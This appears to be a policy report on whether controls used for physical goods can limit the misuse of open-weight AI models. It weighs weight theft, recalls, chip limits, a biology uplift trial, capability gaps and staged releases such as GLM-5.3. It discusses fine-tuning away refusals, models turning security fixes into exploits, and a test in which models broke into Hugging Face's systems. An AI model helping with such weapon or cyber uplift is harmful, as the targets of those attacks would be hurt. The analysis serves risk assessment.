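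Patching the vulnerable computers was the most effective remedy. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on 14 March, a month before the tools appeared, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch's release, and its victims were mainly organisations that hadn't installed it. A security researcher also stopped the first version within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran, but this was partly luck and planners shouldn't rely on it.

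WannaCry is a better precedent for how a model would spread than for the harm that would follow. EternalBlue, the exploit WannaCry used, worked against one flaw and became much less useful as people installed the patch. A capable model can look for other flaws, so no single patch makes it harmless. But WannaCry ran on its victims' machines and needed almost no computing power from its operators, while a large model needs expensive hardware, which may limit misuse even after the file has been copied.

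### Why recall and buyer checks fail after the first leak

Suppose a developer asks 10,000 holders to delete a model and 99% of them do. If all holders were equally dangerous and nobody made any more copies, the chance of a disaster in the earlier example would fall from 9.5% to 0.1%. But the 100 who keep the model probably include most of the people who meant to misuse it, and they might learn from the recall which model is worth keeping. Any of them could also publish it again.

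A recall could still get download sites and cloud companies to remove the model. This would inconvenience casual users, especially those who can't run it on their own machines, but it would do little to stop a group that already has the file and the hardware to run it.

Checks on buyers protect less when the product is a file, because an approved buyer can leak it to the people the seller rejected. Suppose 1,000 people want a machine tool and ten of them are dangerous. If the seller's checks catch nine of the ten, only one dangerous buyer gets the machine. If the product is a file and the checks are just as good, each of the 990 honest buyers might still have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it to the public. The chance that at least one of them does is 63%, and the nine rejected buyers can then get the file too. The seller therefore has to be right about every buyer's security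 as well as their intentions.

End-use checks are more useful when only a few organisations receive the weights. With five customers instead of 990, the chance of a leak in the example is about 0.5%. The developer could also require each customer to keep the file in a guarded data centre and allow inspections. These checks would still be weaker than they are for a machine tool, because an inspector can see what a machine is doing but can't establish that nobody copied the file last month.

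### How many running instances fit on 750 chips?

Anyone who copies a model's weights still needs chips to run it, and chips are much harder to copy than files. To run at a useful speed, the model's weights normally have to fit in the chips' memory. A model with a trillion parameters, or weights, stored at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 12.5 chips. The model also needs working memory for the text of each task, so 16 chips is more realistic. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves 280 for the tasks.

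The November 2026 US rule on rented computing has a threshold of about 750 H100s, which is enough to run 46 instances of the model at once, at 16 chips each.

Each instance can serve many tasks at once, because the chips can apply the weights to many pieces of text in the same pass. If each task needs 5 gigabytes of working memory, one instance has room for 56 tasks and all 46 instances have room for 2,576. Tasks with very long documents or histories need more memory, and at 20 gigabytes each, the total would be 644. Each task may also run more slowly when it shares the chips with others.

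The number of instances is an upper bound only for the stated chip and file size. The threshold also equals about 750 Nvidia H200s, according to The Vanguard USA, and each has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten H200s could replace the 16 H100s, so the same threshold would allow 75 instances. A holder could also compress the weights to half a byte each, usually with some loss of quality. Eight H100s could then hold an instance with half the working memory, and 750 H100s could hold 93 such instances.

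Real models can be harder to run than this example suggests. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is a survey by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's set-up for serving Kimi K3 has 64 or more chips. At 64 chips each, 750 chips would hold 11 instances. Companies use such set-ups to serve many customers quickly, so someone with the weights who can accept slower output could probably manage with fewer chips. Even so, most people who can download Kimi K3 couldn't run it on hardware they own.

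### Advice needs much less hardware than a large operation

The hardware limit helps defenders when a model has to work on many targets at once. Suppose an attacker tries to break into 100,000 organisations, and each attempt occupies one task slot for ten hours. An attacker with 750 chips, enough to run 2,576 tasks at once, could finish in about 16 days. With a single instance on 16 chips, which has room for 56 tasks, the same work would take about two years, and many of the targets would have fixed the flaws by then. The number of chips therefore affects both the scale of the operation and how long defenders have to react.

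A person who wants advice needs far less. In the laboratory trial described below, participants with access to AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day. If each answer took a minute, one instance with 56 slots could serve about 3,500 such people every day. A limit of 46 instances, or even two, would not stop a small group from getting all the advice it could use. Limits on chips are therefore a poor safeguard against a biological or chemical scenario in which the model acts as a tutor.

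Hardware limits can also fail against a cyber attack. WannaCry spread to hospitals without anyone having to direct it at each one. If someone holding the weights can use one instance of the model to write software that spreads by itself, the later stages of the attack need no instances. An assessor should apply the hardware limit only to the parts of an attack that need the model to keep running.

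Renting makes the limit partly a matter of money. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that a run of up to 100 million tokens on a simulated corporate network costs about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, so a holder running its own copy might pay more or less. A well-funded group could still afford many attempts, since $1 million would pay for more than 21,000 runs at the GLM-5.2 price. Most of those runs would fail, because GLM-5.2 on average got only about a third of the way through the simulation, even with no human defenders.

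Performance limits, which governments apply to goods such as missiles, are also weaker when a model can be run many times at little cost. If a developer never publishes a model that scores above some level on a hacking test, someone with the weights of a weaker model might make up for the difference with more attempts, much as a buyer could once link several permitted computers to replace a forbidden one. They could also train the model further. A performance limit on published models is still worthwhile for tasks that a weaker model can't do however often it tries.

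### Smaller models and cheaper computing

The hardware limit loosens as developers fit more capability into fewer weights. In September 2026, the best open model that fitted on a single server scored 52.6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and the best for a single chip scored 40. Mozilla found that these scores were about 10 and 23 points below the top score. So for now, a holder with modest hardware gives up a lot of capability.

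Using a smaller model may mean giving up capability only temporarily. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier models within a year or less. If that continues, a desktop computer next year will run a model as capable as one that needs a small data centre this year.

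A small model that matches last year's frontier models on general tests could still differ from them in ways that matter for misuse. Small models tend to store less factual knowledge, as the experiments on Llama models of different sizes showed, so a small model might program equally well but store less information about biology. Someone holding the weights could make up for some of this by giving the model documents.

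Computing has also become cheaper. Mozilla reports that the price of using the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. If prices for today's best models fell at the same rate, an operation that costs $1 million now would cost about $110,000 in two years. The trend isn't smooth, though. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its list prices for output by 2.3 to 4.6 times. Prices also reflect competition and subsidies.

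An assessor who treats scarce hardware as a limit on misuse should date the estimate, because the same number of chips will later run more or better instances. People who already have the weights can gain from this just by waiting.

### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

Some harms require work that computing cannot replace. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

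The team randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no scientific instruction, and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. Most staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

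Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis they designed after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit.

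The trial had little power to detect a difference in the core tasks because so few people finished them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. So the trial is decent evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025, but it can't show that the effect was zero.

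The trial by Hong and colleagues is better evidence that laboratory skill was still an obstacle. More than nine in ten participants failed with or without AI, in a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked. A real group would also have to set up the laboratory, obtain the materials and combine the separate tasks into a complete project, none of which the trial tested.

A low success rate doesn't necessarily limit harm when many people can try. At 5.2%, 1,000 similar attempts would produce about 52 successes at the core tasks. But each attempt needs a laboratory, equipment and biological materials, and their scarcity would prevent 1,000 attempts. Copying a model doesn't supply them, and governments can license suppliers and check their customers. Controls on physical materials may therefore be the most dependable part of the assessment for a biological scenario. They don't limit cyber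 attacks, which may need no unusual materials.

### Why models from mid-2025 can't bound later ones

Several of the participants' problems came from the models, and later models may not share them. In the hardest task, the AI often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Some participants also used it badly. About 40% never uploaded a picture for it to examine, although cell culture depends partly on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A stronger model might ask for a picture.

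The trial also measured the average effect on ordinary novices, most of them undergraduates, who could use the models only during the sessions. A determined group could work for years, choose its most able member, or train a model for the job. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", and they note that newer biology-specific tools have fewer of the errors they saw.

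Models with general ability comparable to those in the trial are already public and outside their developers' control. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. GPT-5, the best-scoring model available to the participants, scored 150, and they had it only for the last part of the trial. The margins of error overlap, and the index doesn't measure biology in particular. But the models in the trial were probably weaker than the open models of late 2026, which limits how much reassurance the trial can offer about them.

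Developers' tests in 2025 were less reassuring than the trial. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models because testing couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. The two findings are compatible, since a test can fail to rule out a danger that a later trial finds to be small. Researchers should repeat the trial with newer models and more participants. Until they do, an assessor can use the 5.2% as a starting point but not as an upper bound.

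### The months before open models catch up

Controls on nuclear material gain time because turning the material into a weapon takes weeks or months. Weights need much less conversion. A holder can download them in hours, and retraining can take less than a day, as it did in the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models. A biological project would still take months because of the laboratory work, but for many cyber attacks the model is ready to use almost at once.

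Open models take time to catch up with closed ones, which gives defenders another kind of warning. If a closed model can do something dangerous today, they may have some months before anyone can download a model that does the same. Open models were an average of four months behind between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models could complete. More recently, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, equalled a closed model released 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

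The gap seems to be larger for hacking. In July 2026, AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber capabilities similar to those of a closed model from February. An October estimate in Epoch AI's list put the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3. These studies used different tests, so they don't show whether the gap has stopped narrowing.

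A single average also hides large differences between tasks. The Decoder reported that in a joint test by the British and American institutes, Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks and couldn't complete the hardest levels. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April 2026. Most of these figures describe the largest open models, so someone with a single server is further behind than they suggest. The comparisons also use public release dates, and developers may have had equally strong private models well before then, so the gap could be longer if an internal model is stolen.

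A thief's advantage from stolen weights lasts roughly as long as public models take to catch up. Suppose a thief can break into 30 of 100 target networks with a stolen model, but only 10 with the best public model. If a new open model can also break into 30 six months later, the stolen model's marginal contribution falls from 20 networks to zero. The thief can still break into 30 networks, and so can everyone who downloads the new model.

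An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that the danger ends when the gap closes. Absolute risk falls only if the targets become harder to attack. The months of warning are valuable only if hospitals, software companies and governments use them to find and fix weaknesses, perhaps with the help of the closed model.

Theft removes even this warning, since the thief has the frontier model immediately. An open model can also shorten the time defenders have between publishing a fix and facing an attack based on it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. The fixes were already public in Firefox's source code but had not yet reached users, so the attacks worked against people still waiting for the update. WannaCry's victims had 59 days to install the relevant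 fix before that attack.

### Which methods carry over

The assessments below apply to a holder who intends harm. The limits would hold better against careless or curious holders, who may comply with a recall or be deterred by a small inconvenience.

| Method used for goods | Result for AI models | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the quantity of the item | Fails | One copy is enough, and the holder can make more |
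| Stocktaking | Fails | Nothing is missing after a copy |
| Tracking what leaves the site | Carries over in part | A limit on outgoing data can slow a theft, but not after the first copy escapes |
| Recall | Fails | The holders who matter most can refuse |
| End-use checks on the weights | Carries over in part | They help with a few well-guarded holders, but one leak defeats them |
| End-use checks on chips | Carries over | Chips stay in one place, though a front company can still deceive the seller |
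| Limit on the quantity of chips | Carries over in part | It restricts large operations much more than advice, and loosens every year |
| Limit on the performance of each item | Carries over in part | A developer can withhold strong models, but holders can retrain weaker ones or use them repeatedly |
| Conversion time of the item | Fails | A holder can download and modify weights in hours or days |
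| Controls on physical materials and equipment | Carries over | A copy of the model doesn't supply them, but many cyber attacks don't need them |
| Comparison with what is available elsewhere | Carries over | It shows how much a model adds, without limiting the total harm |

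## How does a worst-case estimate lead to a decision?

A developer uses a worst-case estimate to decide whether to publish a model's weights or, if it plans to keep them private, how well to protect them. The same estimate can justify different levels of caution in the two cases, because a release gives the weights to everyone, while a theft gives them to one thief, at least at first. The developer also can't take back a release, though it can improve its security later.

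### How much security a closed model needs

Suppose a security upgrade would cut the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 2%. If a stolen copy of the model would cause $100 million of harm on average, the upgrade prevents $3 million of expected harm a year. If a stolen copy of a stronger model would cause $10 billion, the same upgrade prevents $300 million a year. If the upgrade costs $50 million a year, it is worth buying only for the stronger model.

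Developers have written this link between capability and security into their safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended at least RAND's SL2 for models that could greatly help with biological weapons or cyber attacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. Anthropic's policy that year required its ASL-3 security standard once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic designed the standard to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not the most capable states. OpenAI required stronger security for models at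 its High level. At the next level, Critical, it said it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

Google's minimum security level for biological weapons risk, SL2, looks low. On RAND's scale, that level is not enough to stop a well-resourced terrorist group from stealing the weights, and such a group is one of the most worrying potential holders in a biological scenario.

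Timing is another difficulty, because a developer may need years to build strong security, while a model's abilities can jump within months. Z.AI wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the hacking ability of its new open model had "developed faster than we expected". A developer should therefore choose its security for the model it expects to have when that security is ready. If it waits for a test to show that a model is dangerous, that model's weights will already be inadequately protected.

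### The case for marginal risk

OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because, as Wallace and colleagues explain, it would have no meaningful way to intervene after publishing the weights. If release is the only thing OpenAI can control, it makes sense to ask how a world with gpt-oss would differ from a world without it, even though an irreversible step usually calls for more attention to the total danger. When anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one prevents little harm and denies people its benefits.

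Tse and colleagues also use comparisons with existing models to decide how much testing a release needs. They want the most intensive tests, outside audits and continuous monitoring for an open model that exceeds the best closed ones, but only a simplified evaluation for a model well below the frontier.

The result depends on which existing models the assessor uses for comparison. The developer of a closed model can filter requests and ban accounts, so a closed model with the same abilities isn't a full substitute for an open one. If an assessor counts the closed model as equally available, the open model's marginal risk will look too small. It is fairer to compare the open model with what a malicious person could already use without supervision.

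### Five small steps to a dangerous model

Assessing only marginal risk can miss a danger that builds up gradually. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could raise capabilities to high or critical levels without any single release making a clear jump, so they recommend considering absolute risk as well.

Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 70 on some test, and the best public model scores 50. Five developers each follow the rule that a release may score no more than 5 points above the best public model. They release one model each, in turn, and every model scores 4 points more than the one before.

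| Release | Score | Points above the previous best | Points above the starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 58 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 62 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 66 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 70 | 4 | 20 |

All five pass, and the last one reaches the danger threshold. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model added little.

This problem comes partly from using test points to measure risk. If beginners almost always fail with a model that scores 66 and often succeed with one that scores 70, the fifth release adds a great deal of risk, and a developer that measured risk directly would notice. But risk may also rise smoothly. If each release adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, no single release stands out, yet the chance is five points higher after the fifth. A government might accept one extra point in return for a useful new model and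 still find five unacceptable.

An absolute limit of 70 would allow the first four releases and stop the fifth. If the tests might understate a model's abilities by 5 points, the limit should be 65, which would stop the fourth release as well. The developers could instead keep the 5-point rule but always measure from the original 50. That would stop the second release at 58, well below the danger threshold, and give up more benefits than necessary.

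The weakness of an absolute limit is that some developers may ignore it. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Once one developer has published a model that scores 70, a second developer gains little safety by withholding its own.

The best rule is probably to apply the absolute limit to the developer who would cross it first, and to judge later developers by the marginal risk they add. Developers should measure marginal risk only against models that people can already download. Otherwise each could excuse its own release by predicting that a rival was about to release a similar model. Once any model crosses the limit, hospitals and governments need to prepare for the higher absolute risk, whoever caused it.

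### Lower thresholds and three zones

In a framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues propose that developers of open models take precautions at a lower score. If the developer of a hosted model takes special precautions at a score of 70, the developer of an open one might take them at 60, to allow for how much people with the weights could raise the score by modifying the model. In the example, the third release would then need extra precautions. The framework doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be.

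Z.AI's models suggest that the allowance may need to be large. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, according to CAISI. It then made GLM-5.3 from the same base model, entirely through further training. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in attacking software through real flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. A holder of GLM-5.2 with Z.AI's skills and resources could presumably have made a similar improvement. Few holders have those, but a state might. An assessor who tested GLM-5.2 only as released would have underestimated what its weights made possible by 30 points.

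After the assessment, the framework places a model in one of three zones.

| Zone | What the assessor has found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the refusals or fine-tunes the model for harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and basic safety practices |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures | Restrict access or release in stages, for example to vetted researchers or through a hosted service |
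| Red | The model has crossed a line that the framework treats as unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights. Restricted access works only until the developer publishes the weights, so a model that still needs restrictions should not be fully released. The developer first has to show that the model now belongs in the green zone. New tests might show that the risk is lower than it seemed, or defenders might have fixed enough of the weaknesses the model could exploit.

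Tse and colleagues recognise the problem of successive releases and advise developers to review periodically whether the overall trend has changed the appropriate threshold. Such a review could lead developers to raise or lower the threshold. If they raise it whenever public models improve, they will repeat the five small steps.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced that it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access in controlled environments, and that Z.AI acknowledged it couldn't control how people used or modified the model after release. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.AI listed 2,436 flaws its models had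 found in 269 open-source projects.

By early September the weights were on Hugging Face, which showed about 410,000 downloads over the previous month. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

Whether two weeks is long enough depends on how fast defenders work. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a period in which selected defenders have a model before everyone else. The head start is useful only if they put their protection in place before attackers get an equivalent model and before the public release. Under Commey's assumptions, the probability is:

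**Chance of a useful head start = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))**

Here τ is the length of the head start in years, μ is the rate at which defenders deploy their protection, and λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute. A rate of 12 a year means an average wait of one month. Commey's illustrative rate for well-equipped attackers is 0.95 a year, which means an average wait of just over a year.

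A two-week head start is useful 36% of the time if a defender needs a month on average, and 85% of the time if the defender needs only a week. The slower defender would need a head start of about ten weeks to do as well. These figures are rough because Commey leaves out leaks from the selected partners and fixes that don't work. Even so, two weeks seems short for open-source projects, which must fix a flaw and then wait for millions of users to install the new version.

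Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, and write that Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But Z.AI made the model and co-wrote the framework. The paper's source is Z.AI's announcement of 14 August, two weeks before the planned release. The announcement can show what the company intended, but not that it finished the tests. Wagner isn't fully independent either, because he gave feedback on the framework. The model card lists many scores for coding and hacking but no results from safety tests, though Z.AI may have shared such results elsewhere.

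The delay was still better than immediate release because it gave some defenders a chance to act. To support a green classification, Z.AI would also need to show what GLM-5.3 could do after malicious fine-tuning and why that was acceptable.

Kimi K3's test results suggest that the concern about open models' hacking abilities was exaggerated, but they are weak evidence about the newer GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in a joint US and UK test, K3 failed to run code of its choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, without their safeguards, managed it on an average of 20. In Z.AI's tests, however, K3 scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench, far below GLM-5.3. Epoch AI later found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks, which is more relevant evidence and gives more reason for concern.

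### Do defenders need open models?

The July 2026 letter supporting open weights appeared three weeks before Z.AI's announcement. Lichtenberg (2026) reported 25 signatories on the first day, 24 July. More than 70 companies had signed within days. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) put the count at 235 by 2 August, including OpenAI.

Nvidia and the letter's other signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and imitate their attacks. They also argue that open models let many teams look for flaws at once, and that if everyone depends on a few closed models, a failure or break-in at one company can affect them all. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but ask for protections tied to harms that have occurred.

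For example, CBS News reported that Hugging Face had recently tried to investigate with closed models after OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test. The closed models' safeguards misclassified its work as an attack, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Developers of closed models could reduce this problem by giving trusted defenders access with fewer restrictions, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

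Commey's model supports part of the signatories' argument. Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. A state might steal the weights or build its own model, while a small hospital has to wait. For each group, the model gives a simple measure of what immediate release adds:

**Extra chance of having the capability after t years = e^(−λt)**

Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for well-equipped attackers and 0.70 for defenders. At those rates, release raises the attackers' chance of having the capability after one year by 39 percentage points and the defenders' chance by 50. But opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get the capability, so release raises their chance by nearly 100 points.

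To compare these gains, suppose the capability would let defenders prevent $10 billion of harm if all of them had it. Well-equipped attackers would cause $8 billion of harm with it, and opportunistic ones $1 billion. Release then prevents about $5 billion of harm and causes about $4.1 billion, so it does slightly more good than harm. If the opportunistic attackers would cause $2 billion instead, release does more harm than good. A large enough permanent loss would also reverse the result. Commey found that each of the four release policies in the model, from controlled access to open weights with minimal restrictions, was best under some assumptions. The model can therefore help identify what people disagree about, but settling the dispute would require better measurements.

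Amodei replied to the letter on Anthropic's behalf on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed that open models increase competition and give customers more control, but rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

His main example was biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that also found that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The letter's argument is much stronger in cybersecurity, where defenders can sometimes release a fix within days. A developer shouldn't use the benefits for network defence to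 justify publishing a model whose main danger is biological.

Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He thought the tests should be global and that China might cooperate, at least on biological weapons. Such tests could show what a model can do, but they would provide less evidence about how quickly hospitals install fixes or how long a vaccine takes to make. Deciding whether to release a model requires that evidence too.

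Both sides have commercial interests. Many of the letter's signatories sell chips or cloud services, or build products on open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. OpenAI had signed the letter, but its president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". A company can support open weights in general and still object to a particular release.

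### Would worst-case reasoning forbid nearly every release?

A critic could object that an imaginative assessor can describe a disaster for any capable model. A developer that had to rule out every such disaster before publishing would never publish, because tests can't prove that a model is safe in everyone's hands. By the same reasoning, the developer could be barred from withholding the model, since in the worst case a defender without it fails to stop an attack.

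This is a good objection to a rule that considers only the worst case. An assessor can avoid it by estimating how likely the bad outcomes are and comparing them with the benefits, including better privacy, independent research and models for neglected languages. Those benefits deserve the same scrutiny as the risks. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, so they had to infer the models' value from research on open science and open-source software.

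Releasing model weights can't be undone, which is a reason for extra caution even when the benefits are large. Suppose a release would bring $10 billion in benefits if the model is safe and cause $200 billion of harm if it is dangerous. The developer can publish now, or first spend three months and $1 billion finding out whether the model is safe. If the chance of danger is 10%, the expected value is minus $11 billion for publishing now and $8 billion for waiting. Waiting is better whenever the chance of danger is above 0.5%.

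The example assumes that three months of testing would settle the question. If the tests provided no new information and defenders didn't use the time to prepare, the delay would only cost money. The fact that a release can't be undone is therefore a much stronger reason for a delay with a specific purpose and an end date than for withholding a model indefinitely.

It is also a problem for the letter's request to tie protections to demonstrated harms, because by the time an open model has caused one, anyone who wants to repeat it may already have the weights. Bengio and colleagues also describe the opposite danger, that governments will act too early and entrench measures that don't work.

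The lack of a catastrophe so far is only limited reassurance. If catastrophes occurred at random, once every ten years on average, there would be about a 74% chance of three years without one. Even at an average of one a year, the chance would be 5%. The record also comes mostly from weaker models. In the example of the five releases, years of safe experience with models that scored 54 and 58 would be little evidence about the first to reach 70.
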